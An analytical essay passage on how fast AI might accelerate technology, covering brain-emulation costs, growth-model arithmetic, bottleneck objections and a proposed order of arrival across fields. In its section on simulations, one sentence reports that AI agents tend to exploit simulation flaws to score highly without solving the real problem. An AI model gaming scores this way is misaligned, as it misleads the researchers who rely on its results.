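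The male fly project mapped neurons about 66 times as fast as the larval one, but it still took longer than its leaders expected. In 2020, the project's leader hoped to finish mapping the fly's full nervous system within two years, according to Scientific American's *Largest Brain Wiring Diagram to Date Is Published*. The team first released the map in October 2025.

The mouse sample covers about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. The programme that produced it began in 2016 with a reported budget of $100 million for three teams. The next target is 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain. Google Research is helping to map a region of this size that is involved in memory.

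### What AI has made cheaper

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping each neuron cost $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, a connectome the size of the male fly's would cost about $17 million.

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading the map another $7–21 billion. Wellcome estimated that the work would take up to 17 years. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so the total cost comes to about $100–300 per neuron.

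Human labour would have accounted for at least 96 per cent of that cost, but AI has since greatly reduced the work. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest tracing methods make at most a tenth as many important errors, which cuts the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. If this held for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall to $400–600 million. However, the review makes this claim only for volumes of about a cubic millimetre, and Januszewski and Jain say that checking and labelling even a fly's neurons still takes years of human effort.

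Better tracing does not make the microscopes faster. Wellcome assumed that 20 electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years. Adding microscopes would shorten this, because each can photograph different slices. A hundred could finish in a year, if someone paid for them and kept them supplied with good slices. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that its connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes. It can also label the proteins at each connection, which mostly don't show up in electron microscopy.

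### Neurons have to be alive

Mapping can wait for better machines because preserved tissue lasts. But to learn how neurons behave, researchers have to record them in a living animal, and no method can yet record more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a roundworm's nervous system. Zebrafish larvae are transparent, but most recordings of this kind capture only about one picture a second, and some of the fish's neurons can fire 50 times in that second. A faster method has recorded about 30,000 neurons at more than 200 pictures a second, but in only one fish.

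Whole-brain recording is much harder in mice, because light scatters in their larger, opaque brains and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep whole-brain recording of mammals out of reach for the foreseeable future. AI could extract more information from each recording and choose which neurons to stimulate, but light would still scatter in living brain tissue.

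The mouse sample is valuable because it combines both kinds of data. The team recorded the animal's neurons while it watched short videos, then mapped the same piece of brain (Princeton University, 2025). With enough paired recordings and maps, AI might learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and proteins, and researchers could then emulate a mouse using only a map of its dead brain.

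### How much does the wiring explain?

Work on the roundworm suggests that emulating a brain takes more than a map of its wiring. Biologists have had the wiring of the worm's roughly 300 neurons since 1986. In 2011, the researcher David Dalrymple wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm was still an open problem in 2020. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* reports that it was still open in 2025, and attributes this to a lack of data on how the neurons behave.

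A fly experiment is more encouraging. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons. They connected the network, without training it, to a simulated body using two fixed rules, one for the senses and one for the legs. The simulated fly found its way round obstacles to 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. The particular wiring clearly matters, because the fly reached only 18 per cent when they shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections.

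The wiring map was not enough to reproduce everything. Outside the body, only seven of 15 pathways with known roles behaved as the team had specified in advance. The simulated neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump failed to activate the leg's jump neuron, because the map leaves out an electrical link that partly connects the two. The simulated fly could learn to avoid an odour only after the team weakened one class of connections to 15 per cent of their mapped strength. Finding such corrections requires measurements from real flies, though AI can help to build and test the models.

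Computing power is a smaller obstacle than these gaps. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of a mouse's whole cortex, with almost ten million neurons, running on a Japanese supercomputer. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator for 100 trillion synapses, roughly the number in a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern AI chip could do the calculations for a simple model of a mouse brain. But the model would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would take four to seven such chips, and moving data between them would slow it down. Large simulations of mammal brains still fill in most of the wiring using statistical rules, because nobody has mapped it.

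### Which has the clearer path?

Brain emulation has a much clearer list of remaining steps than nanotechnology. Researchers can track the cost of mapping each neuron, the share of neurons they can record and how well a model predicts behaviour. They can also work on several steps at once, so one laboratory can map a mouse brain while another is still trying to emulate a fly's. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats scanning a particular brain and working out how neurons function as largely independent problems.

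The list could still grow, because nobody knows whether a faithful emulation must include hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells or the state of individual molecules. If AI can infer what neurons do from labelled maps, emulating a mammal's brain would depend mainly on imaging and money. If it can't, researchers may need a way to record the activity of a whole living mammalian brain, which may not be physically possible.

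This makes emulations of smaller brains easier to place in the order of arrivals. A summary of State of Brain Emulation (2025) suggests that researchers could build a research prototype emulating a brain of under a million neurons within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars. For a human brain, it sets a mapping budget of $100 billion, or little more than $1 for each of the 86 billion neurons, and projects that the cost per neuron will approach $1 by around 2030. But a map would not show how the neurons work, so a date for a human emulation could easily be wrong by decades.

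Atomically precise manufacturing is even harder to place, because nobody knows how many generations of tools it needs or whether the last one is possible. In its review, the National Research Council gave a rough date for only one route. If chipmakers kept halving their smallest features every five years, they would pattern individual atoms in about 2046, but the council warned that silicon transistors would stop working before then. Factories that build large objects molecule by molecule could come long after 2046, though a protein machine that can build stiffer tools could bring them much sooner.

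## How much faster technology as a whole could advance

Technology as a whole could advance much faster even if nanotechnology and brain emulation never arrive, as long as enough other fields advance. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI will more likely than not bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. That period starts soon after AI systems can together do almost all the cognitive work of human researchers.

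They measure progress by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They assume that productivity normally grows by 1.25 per cent a year, which multiplies it by about 3.5 over a century.

### From research effort to a century of progress

The argument begins with AI research effort, measured as the number of human researchers who would contribute as much. In March 2025, the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let AI research effort grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year.

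The conservative case assumes that power shortages stop training runs from growing and that AI does not set off a self-sustaining loop of better software. Each year, models still become 2.5 times as efficient, and the computing power used to run them doubles. Together, these gains increase AI research effort about ten-million-fold over ten years. In the aggressive case, it grows a hundred-trillion-fold.

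More effort does not bring proportionally more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

Growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^0.75 ÷ (level of technology)^2.4

The first exponent accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so a hundred times as much effort makes progress only about 30 times faster. The second accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Between 1930 and 2020, research effort rose about 20-fold while the pace of progress stayed roughly constant.

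To make progress ten times as fast at once, effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. To keep up that pace as problems get harder, it then has to grow by 40 per cent a year, which makes it 29 times larger after a decade. Multiplying the two gives a rise of about 600-fold. In practice effort would climb gradually, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also use a rounder figure of 1,000. They calculate that the ten-million-fold rise would bring more than 300 years of progress in the decade. (Solving the equation for smooth growth gives less favourable figures, a required rise of about 2,700-fold and a result of about 280 years, but the conclusion is the same.)

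### Testing the allowance for physical limits

So far, the calculation treats research as pure thought. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse require ten times as much cognitive effort, a 10,000-fold rise instead of 1,000. Their conservative case exceeds this by a factor of a thousand. (Their summary gives the slower case as ten-billion-fold, but the figures in their table multiply to ten million.)

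The allowance rests on a formula in a footnote:

Research effort = (cognitive work)^0.7 × (physical inputs)^0.3

The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of American research spending. If physical inputs don't grow, a 600-fold rise in research effort requires 600^(1/0.7), or about 9,300, times as much cognitive work. That is close to 10,000, so the allowance is about right if the formula is correct. The ten-million-fold rise would still produce roughly 170 years of progress in the decade.

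But this formula is a geometric mean, which sets the bottleneck parameter θ to zero, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. A laboratory that did 9,300 times as much thinking could do the work of 600 laboratories without buying any instruments. Jones puts θ at about −1 for the typical field, and the result drops sharply as θ falls. The table keeps the 70:30 weights and assumes that cognitive work grows ten-million-fold while physical inputs stay the same.

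| θ | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | 79,000-fold |
| −0.1 | 3,700-fold |
| −0.2 | 260-fold |
| −0.5 | 11-fold |
| −1 | 3.3-fold |

Effort can therefore rise 600-fold only if θ is above about −0.2. If θ is −1, effort rises by much less than the 21.5-fold needed to start the decade at ten times the old pace. Even if laboratories can move their money to the slow tasks, as Jones assumes, it rises only about 11-fold. The tenfold allowance assumes away the strong bottlenecks that sceptics worry about, so it is less cautious than it looks.

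Evidence from AI research is inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu found that thinking and computing power could replace each other much more easily than this formula assumes when they counted experiments one way, and hardly at all when they counted them another way.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people would buy more equipment and that robots would eventually run the experiments. If θ is −1, physical inputs would have to grow about 180-fold in ten years, doubling every 16 months. Robot factories might eventually grow that fast, but probably not in the first few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to come first and set off the industrial growth. With strong bottlenecks, though, the century of progress couldn't happen until robots had expanded the physical inputs.

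More equipment would not shorten the time taken by research steps that must happen in sequence, a limit MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss in another footnote. If AI systems first do all the research that can run in parallel, additional researchers will have less and less to do while they wait for results. The pace of progress might then rise only with the logarithm of research effort. In that case, a ten-million-fold increase in effort would make progress 13 times as fast, even if ideas did not get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this assumption their case "no longer seems clear".

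The estimate should be lowered further, because research effort would reach ten million times its starting level only at the end of the decade. If effort grew at a steady rate, progress would average about seven times its old pace, bringing 70 years of progress rather than 100. The aggressive case would still bring about 130 years.

### The average field or the slowest

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that slow fields cannot hold back the total, because overall progress is an average. This makes it easy to leave out a slow field like particle physics. But the fields they expect to advance fastest, such as mathematics and computer science, directly improve only part of what people buy. If those fields improved a tenth of the economy and everything else kept its old pace, they would have to advance 91 times as fast as before for the average speed-up to be tenfold.

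Jones doubts that an average is the right measure. In his model, slow tasks hold back each field, and he expects slow fields to hold back the economy in the same way. He calls this a "double bottleneck". People need food, housing, transport and medical care, and much better software cannot replace any of them.

If one of two equally important sectors advances 100 times as fast as before and the other does not speed up, the arithmetic mean of their speed-ups is 50.5. The harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the slow sector, is 1.98.

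The arithmetic mean can be right at first even if Jones is right later. Each sector starts with half the economy, so overall growth starts as the simple average of the two sectors' growth rates. But if people need both sectors' products, they spend a shrinking share of their income on the ones that become cheap. The table shows how many years of normal progress such an economy would complete. The last column uses the harmonic mean of the two sectors' productivity levels, with normal growth of 1.25 per cent a year.

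| Years elapsed | Progress if each sector keeps half the weight | Progress under the harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 years | 36 years |
| 2 | 101 years | 51 years |
| 3 | 152 years | 57 years |
| 5 | 253 years | 60 years |
| 10 | 505 years | 65 years |

Under the harmonic mean, most of the gain comes in the first two years. After that, the fast sector's products are so cheap that further improvement adds little, and economic growth falls back to the slow sector's rate.

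MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote that a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive. Farming employed a large share of American workers in 1900 and now produces less than 1 per cent of the country's output. But people spend far more on computing than they did when it was expensive, because they have found so many new uses for it. The harmonic mean may therefore give too low an estimate for technologies that create new uses as they get cheaper.

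Economists' models differ on how much bottlenecks would limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes several models in which sectors or tasks that are hard to improve limit growth. It contrasts them with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

Human health illustrates Jones's second bottleneck, because the failure of one organ can kill someone whose other organs are healthy. An adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years. If four diseases each caused a quarter of deaths at every age, curing one would therefore add a little over three years of life, curing two would add eight, and curing three would add 16. Most of the possible gain would depend on curing the last disease, however quickly researchers had cured the others.

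Neither kind of average measures danger well. MacAskill and Moorhouse focus largely on the challenges that fast progress would bring, including new weapons of mass destruction. One such weapon could be disastrous even if housing and hospitals had barely changed, so the fastest-advancing field may matter most when assessing danger.

### Institutions, open-ended work and nature

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think people and organisations will set the pace of change, and that forecasts of a compressed century often leave this out. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

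The comparison with electricity suits a forecast of productivity, because an invention raises productivity only when people use it. American manufacturers began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but much of the gain came in the 1920s, after they had redesigned their factories around the motors.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a fixed lag of a few years would delay the century of progress without cancelling it. This is correct if every invention reaches users a few years late. But if a regulator can assess only 50 drugs a year and companies start submitting 500, the queue grows every year. Patients then get new drugs only as fast as the regulator can assess them, until somebody reforms the regulator. Kapoor and colleagues think such reform is possible. They want researchers to start from the fact that clinical trials are slow and ask what prevents companies from testing more drugs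 in simulation.

They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. This challenges an earlier step in the argument, because MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade begins only when AI can do nearly all of a researcher's thinking. The main evidence for this chasm is the two rejected papers in the study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues. Two papers cannot establish a trend, so the gap is better supported than the claim that it is growing.

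Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also doubts that the decade will start soon. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that there was too little evidence to expect AI to improve itself by many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil gives such improvement a 10 to 20 per cent chance within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His forecast concerns when fast progress might begin, so it is compatible with a century of progress in the 2040s.

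Duraisamy's objection, that nature limits the pace of some research, would matter most even after full automation. He guesses that AI could address 90 per cent of what slows mathematics, which would speed it up at most tenfold, compared with 1.4 times for commercial aviation. The simple average of these two limits is 5.7 and the harmonic mean is 2.5, so a world made up equally of such fields would fall short of a tenfold speed-up by either measure.

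Duraisamy accepts that a breakthrough in thinking might produce a tool that removes a physical step. The objection is therefore strongest for work such as flight-testing an aircraft, where engineers need to know how the actual machine behaves, and weaker where an experiment is one of several ways to get an answer.

### Is mathematics evidence about laboratories?

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics, where models went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to having solved a Millennium Prize problem three years later.

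The philosopher Toby Ord objects in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. Patel replies that this makes the results more impressive, since AI achieved them without those abilities. He adds that AI companies need such abilities less than mathematicians do, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while a company mainly wants a training method that works and can find one by patiently combining known ideas.

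*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) grants that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, but argues that narrow progress can become general. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it later proved useful for generating text and images. The argument is reasonable for AI research, where many results are easy to score.

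The inference from faster AI research to faster laboratory research is much weaker. Patel forecasts how capable AI will become, but an AI as good as the best biologist would not necessarily make biology ten times as fast. In terms of Amdahl's law, mathematics provides evidence about how much AI can speed up the cognitive share of research, but not about how large the physical share is in other fields, because mathematics involves almost no physical work.

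AI's progress in mathematics makes it more likely that laboratories will have very capable AI soon. That should bring forward the date when they reach their maximum rate of progress, but it should not change estimates of that maximum by much. That would require evidence that AI can replace experiments or make do with far fewer, which proving theorems cannot provide.

Even digital research is still far from a tenfold speed-up. Patel cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

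### What would favour each side

Jones's proposed test of θ would also test the tenfold allowance. If a laboratory with 100 times as much AI as today produced substantially more than one with the same equipment but only ten times as much AI, θ would be close to zero and the allowance would look reasonable. If the extra AI added little, Jones's model would be the better guide. Biologists and materials scientists could run this test now by counting confirmed results rather than proposals.

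Household and company spending patterns would help settle the dispute about averages. If fast-improving products kept or increased their share of spending as they became cheaper, as computing has, overall progress could follow the average for a long time. If their share shrank, as farming's did, overall progress would depend increasingly on the slow sectors.

The best evidence on the institutional argument would come from countries that changed their rules. If one country approved drugs on less trial data and patients there soon had several times as many effective treatments, institutions would have been the main obstacle. If companies still needed as long to find out which drugs worked, Duraisamy's limits would matter more. Kapoor and colleagues also plan to repeat their open-ended research tests with newer models. If experts accepted the resulting papers, that would count against a widening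 gap.

A century of progress in a decade would require productivity to grow by about 12.5 per cent a year, ten times the normal rate. The two-sector economy above completes 51 years of progress in its first two years and only 14 in the next eight, so a year or two of growth at that rate would not prove MacAskill and Moorhouse right. Growth would have to stay high after software had become cheap, which could happen only if the prices of things like houses, aircraft and medical care were also falling quickly.

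## Whether the bottlenecks imply a predictable order of arrivals

The bottlenecks imply at least a rough order, in which software would probably become cheaper before houses, aircraft and medical care. Fields differ in how long a test takes, how researchers check success, how much usable data they have, how much capital they need, and whose approval they must get.

| Case | Test cycle | How researchers check success | Usable data | Capital needed | Approval by people |
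|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Minutes to a day | Proof assistant | Nearly 300,000 theorems in Lean's library, plus whatever AI proves | $100–1,000 of computing for a typical attempt, millions for the hardest | None for a proof, referees for publication |
| Software and AI research | Minutes for code, up to months for a large training run | Test suites and benchmarks | Plentiful | $120,000–165,000 for a large rewrite, far more for large training runs | Little |
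| Protein structures | Minutes to predict, months or years to measure | Comparison with a measured structure | More than 260,000 structures | $100,000–300,000 per measured structure | Little |
| Materials | Hours in a furnace, months to test durability | X-ray patterns, which experts can dispute | About 200,000 known crystals, few recorded failures | $300 million to launch one company with a robotic laboratory | Little |
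| Medicines | Months to four years for each trial phase | Comparison with a placebo or an older drug | Many laboratory results, but cells and animals are poor guides to people | $2.6 billion per drug | Regulators, ethics committees, patients |
| Chips, fusion and accelerators | Three months for a wafer, years or decades for a new machine | Performance of the finished machine | Plentiful from existing machines, none beyond their range | About $20 billion for a large chip factory or the next collider | Permits, and governments for public machines |
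| Robots | Seconds for an action, six months to over two years for a factory | Failures per hour of work | Scarce and expensive | $30,000–150,000 per robot, plus factories | Little in closed factories, regulators on roads |
| Nanotechnology and brain emulation | Unknown, probably years for each generation of tools | Instruments that partly don't exist yet | Complete brain maps for flies, none for mammals | A few hundred million dollars for a small brain, unknown for nanotechnology | Little so far |

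### Three orders instead of one

The test cycle and the quality of the check matter most for research results. They affect both how quickly researchers learn and how good AI becomes at the work. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI quoted in Willison (2025), adds that the AI must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts and get a score. Mathematics meets all these conditions. A clinical trial produces a score, but doctors can't return a patient to the start of an illness and try a thousand other drugs. In digital fields, AI therefore learns the work more easily, and the work itself takes less time.

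Prototypes depend more on equipment and construction, and products on factories and approval. So the table suggests a different order for each.

| Group | Research results | Working prototypes | Saleable or approved products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mathematics, software and AI research | Software and AI systems | Software and AI systems |
| 2 | Protein structures | Robots, materials, designed proteins | Robots for closed factories |
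| 3 | Robots, materials, medicines | Chips, medicines | Chips |
| 4 | Chips, fusion, particle physics | Fusion machines, accelerators | Medicines, materials |
| 5 | Nanotechnology, emulation of mammal brains | Nanotechnology, emulation of mammal brains | Fusion power, nanotechnology, emulation of mammal brains |

Mathematics appears only in the results column, because a theorem reaches users through something else, usually software. Protein structures likewise reach patients through medicines, which have to go through the same trials.

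Chip researchers wait longer than drug researchers for early results, but their field takes less time overall. Drug researchers can see how cells respond to a compound within days or weeks, while chip engineers wait about three months for a finished wafer. A new chip factory, though, reaches full output in three to five years, whereas trials and review take about eight years of a 12-year drug project. The factory costs nearly eight times as much as the drug, so a field that needs a lot of capital is not necessarily slow.

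Materials move later in the order for a different reason. A robot can make a sample in hours, but a new class of materials has typically taken 10 to 20 years to reach its first use.

These orders apply to projects that start when automated research does. Actual arrival dates also depend on how much work is left:

Years until arrival = years of work left at the old pace ÷ speed-up

A technology in a field that speeds up only slightly can still arrive first if it was nearly finished. Five remaining years of work take 3.3 years if the field speeds up 1.5 times, while 40 remaining years take four even if the field speeds up tenfold. The psoriasis drug zasocitinib, for example, could win approval in March 2027, and a fusion plant whose builders started years ago could produce electricity before a new battery material gets through its tests.

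### How the forecast of March 2025 has fared

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted that AI would speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most. They expected less explosive progress where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

By December 2026, mathematics had advanced at least as much as expected, with hundreds of new results, including a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Computer science had also advanced quickly. AI had found algorithms that theorists thought impossible and rewritten large programs in days or months, although experts rejected its two attempts at open-ended AI research.

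Computational biology is the least convincing of the three. AI can speed up some of its routine work. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an AI agent that took five minutes to find which genes differed in activity between samples, a job for which two bioinformatics facilities allow 10 to 12 hours. But the field's biggest success, AlphaFold 2, came years before the forecast, and models of how cells respond to genetic changes have not reliably beaten simple rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse grouped the field with mathematics because researchers can use reasoning and simulation in both. The comparison table suggests putting it lower, since biologists still need a laboratory to test predictions about cells.

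CERN switched off the Large Hadron Collider, particle physicists' most powerful machine, on 29 June 2026 for an upgrade, so they cannot collect new data there until it restarts, which is planned for 2030. The upgraded machine should eventually produce collisions at up to ten times the rate of the original design. Its successor would not produce data until about 2045. AI has made it much faster to analyse old collisions, though, which was not in the forecast.

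Drug development has also gone as predicted. Bilodeau reported in July 2026 that few AI drugs had reached human trials and that it was still unclear whether AI would produce better drugs. In November, AIAIAI.FYI still listed no AI drugs with full FDA approval.

This record only modestly supports the forecast. Picking three of the five fields at random would identify the fastest three one time in ten. The forecast was also about AI that can do almost all the thinking in research, which did not yet exist. 21 months is also too short to test the prediction about drugs, because even a greatly accelerated programme that began in March 2025 would probably still have been in trials.

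### Going round a bottleneck

Particle physics offers good evidence that intelligence can sometimes work around a physical limit. Analysing one set of collider data typically takes up most of a student's or junior researcher's time for years. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 do this work. From a short prompt, the agents chose which collisions to use, estimated the background and the errors, ran the statistics and wrote a report. Other agents reviewed each stage. The agents then needed a person's permission to look at the full data, a standard precaution against adjusting the method to get a desired answer.

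One analysis measured how often Higgs bosons decay into tau particles, and its result matched the published one. Another used data from ALEPH, a detector at the collider that CERN closed in 2000, to map how quarks radiate energy as they turn into sprays of particles. As far as Moreno and colleagues know, nobody had made this measurement in collisions between electrons and positrons. They call it a candidate that other physicists should check, and expect people to remain heavily involved in complex analyses.

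*A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the $Z$+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) argues that human time is the scarcest resource in this kind of analysis, so agents could make existing experiments much more productive. If that is right, results from recorded collisions belong in the second group rather than the fourth. Discoveries that need higher energies stay in the fourth group, because existing experiments haven't produced the collisions that agents would need to analyse.

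Faster substitutes for experiments could speed up other fields. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI will help science more by speeding up experiments and simulations than by using agents to link existing tools. Its example is AI models of the forces between atoms, which are nearly as accurate as a full quantum calculation but need a fraction of the computation. Chemists can use these models to reject poor materials sooner, but they still have to make the good ones.

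Simulations also have flaws, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that AI agents are particularly good at exploiting them to get a high score without solving the real problem. It also points out that AI has improved the choice of plants for breeding, but that a drought-resistant crop still has to grow for one or more seasons in several climates. Breeders can shorten such waits. In the 1940s, Norman Borlaug halved the time between generations of wheat by growing two a year, at two sites in Mexico with different seasons.

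Intelligence could therefore move parts of a field up one or two groups in the order of results. It would change the order of products much less, because a company that replaces an experiment usually has to convince a regulator or customer that the substitute is reliable.

### Tools that release other fields

Cheap genome sequencing, which was developed for other purposes, provided the evolutionary data AlphaFold needed. Robots could similarly help laboratories. Forethought's note on robot factories says that some technologies may speed up only after robots have begun to expand the equipment available for experiments.

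Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a protein-engineering project that took six months with automated testing, including shipping delays. The researchers thought that better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. At best, the project would go 13 to 26 times faster without any change in how proteins behave. Some laboratory work has less time to save. Hebenstreit and colleagues also cite a robotic chemistry system that made 20 compounds in 72 hours, compared with 120 hours by hand, which is only 1.7 times faster.

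Robots would help materials more than medicines, because a furnace can run at any hour, whereas drug trials need volunteers. Robots could therefore put materials ahead of medicines, which the table ranks equally for products. AI might also make some drug trials slower. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* notes that more personalised treatments would divide patients into smaller groups. If 3,000 people with a disease are willing to join a trial each year, a 300-person trial takes about five weeks to recruit. If researchers split the disease into ten equally common types and test a separate drug for each, every 300-person trial takes a year to recruit.

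Robots would change the dates of progress in laboratory fields more than the order, because they would speed up most of these fields at about the same time. They also make one part of the order easier to predict, since a field held back by a lack of robots can only make its fastest progress after robotics does.

### Money and political priority

Europe's next collider would cost about $19 billion. Physics Today reports that CERN's member states may be unable to pay more, partly because many are spending more on defence. Private donors have pledged $1 billion. China has a design for a similar machine but has left it out of its plan for 2026 to 2030, and its physicists will try again if the European project has not been approved by 2029. Budgets could therefore determine where the next collider is built and whether anyone builds it in the 2040s.

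Chip factories cost a similar amount, but their owners can expect customers to pay for them. The $56 billion that TSMC planned to invest in 2026 would buy almost three of these colliders. If governments wanted a collider as badly as companies want chips, they could end the wait for funding. They would still have to dig a 91-kilometre tunnel, so the collider would probably still arrive well after the factories.

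The COVID-19 vaccines are the best case for this objection. Moderna's was ready in less time than it takes to build a chip factory. But money worked so well partly because the virus was spreading fast, which let the trials produce results quickly. The same spending would not make Alzheimer's disease progress faster in trial patients.

Money and politics can easily change the order of fields within a group. They can also move a project up a group or more if it is mainly waiting for a factory, a committee or enough volunteers, but they have much less effect if it is waiting for a disease to develop.

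### One insight in place of a long programme

AlphaFold made a huge measuring programme unnecessary. Measuring the structures of the 200 million proteins that Google DeepMind has predicted would cost $20 trillion, at $100,000 each. A forecaster in 2010 who looked only at how long each experiment took would have expected protein structures to arrive much later in the order. But AlphaFold still needed an archive of measured structures that had taken half a century to build.

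A new idea can also transform the search for a drug without changing the trials that follow. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that researchers had found 20 new classes of antibiotic by 1962 but only a handful since, the last arguably in 1987. AI models that screen millions of molecules have revived the search. Finding a new class could end decades of failure, but the drug would still have to pass the same trials as any other.

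This objection matters most for the technologies expected to arrive last. For example, a way to build stiff machines directly from proteins could bring nanotechnology forward by decades and put it ahead of fusion power. But nobody can say which field will get such an insight, so the possibility lowers confidence in the order, especially for distant technologies, without favouring any other order.

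### Which parts of the order to trust

None of the four objections overturns the claim that digital fields will speed up before physical ones. Better simulations, robot control and experimental design come largely from digital work, so physical fields would usually benefit after digital ones had advanced. The order would reverse only if physical tests became about as quick and cheap as running a program, or if a shortage of chips held back digital work for years.

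We can also safely expect a laboratory result well before an approved drug. Every drug must follow this order because trials need a compound to test. The length of the gap is less certain, as the COVID-19 vaccines showed, but for a disease that progresses slowly it will probably be years, even with excellent AI. New chips should usually reach buyers faster than new medicines reach patients, though an emergency could reverse this. Whether new medicines or new materials would arrive first is close to a guess.

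Claims about whether nanotechnology or brain emulation will arrive first are the weakest. The remaining steps to emulation are clearer, which is a reason to expect it first. However, Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, stresses the importance of nanoscale probes for recording neurons. At least some nanotechnology has to come before emulation if emulating a mammal's brain requires such probes, but not if AI can work out how neurons behave from a map of a dead brain.

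Very few people have tried to estimate these dates. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects that superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of starting to invent things. It objects that such forecasts consider how capable AI will be but seldom how hard each technology is to build. Epoch AI proposes choosing a specific technology, stating how many AI workers there are and what equipment they control, and estimating how long they would need to build it. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Binder's design for a simple solar power system that robots could double within weeks.

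Theoretical analysis can show that a technology is possible long before anyone builds it, as Tsiolkovsky's analysis of rockets did in 1903. But no one could have predicted from his calculation that the first rocket would reach space in 1944. Similar studies of nanotechnology and brain emulation might therefore identify the slowest steps in developing each without showing which technology will arrive first.

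People can influence the order most where it is least certain. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* suggests investing in technologies that would help society handle later ones, such as tools for forecasting and coordination, and speeding up or slowing down adoption. Funders could also start the slowest steps early. A study that needs to follow people for ten years will finish sooner if it begins before AI is ready to use the results, and adding more intelligence later can't make up for a late start.
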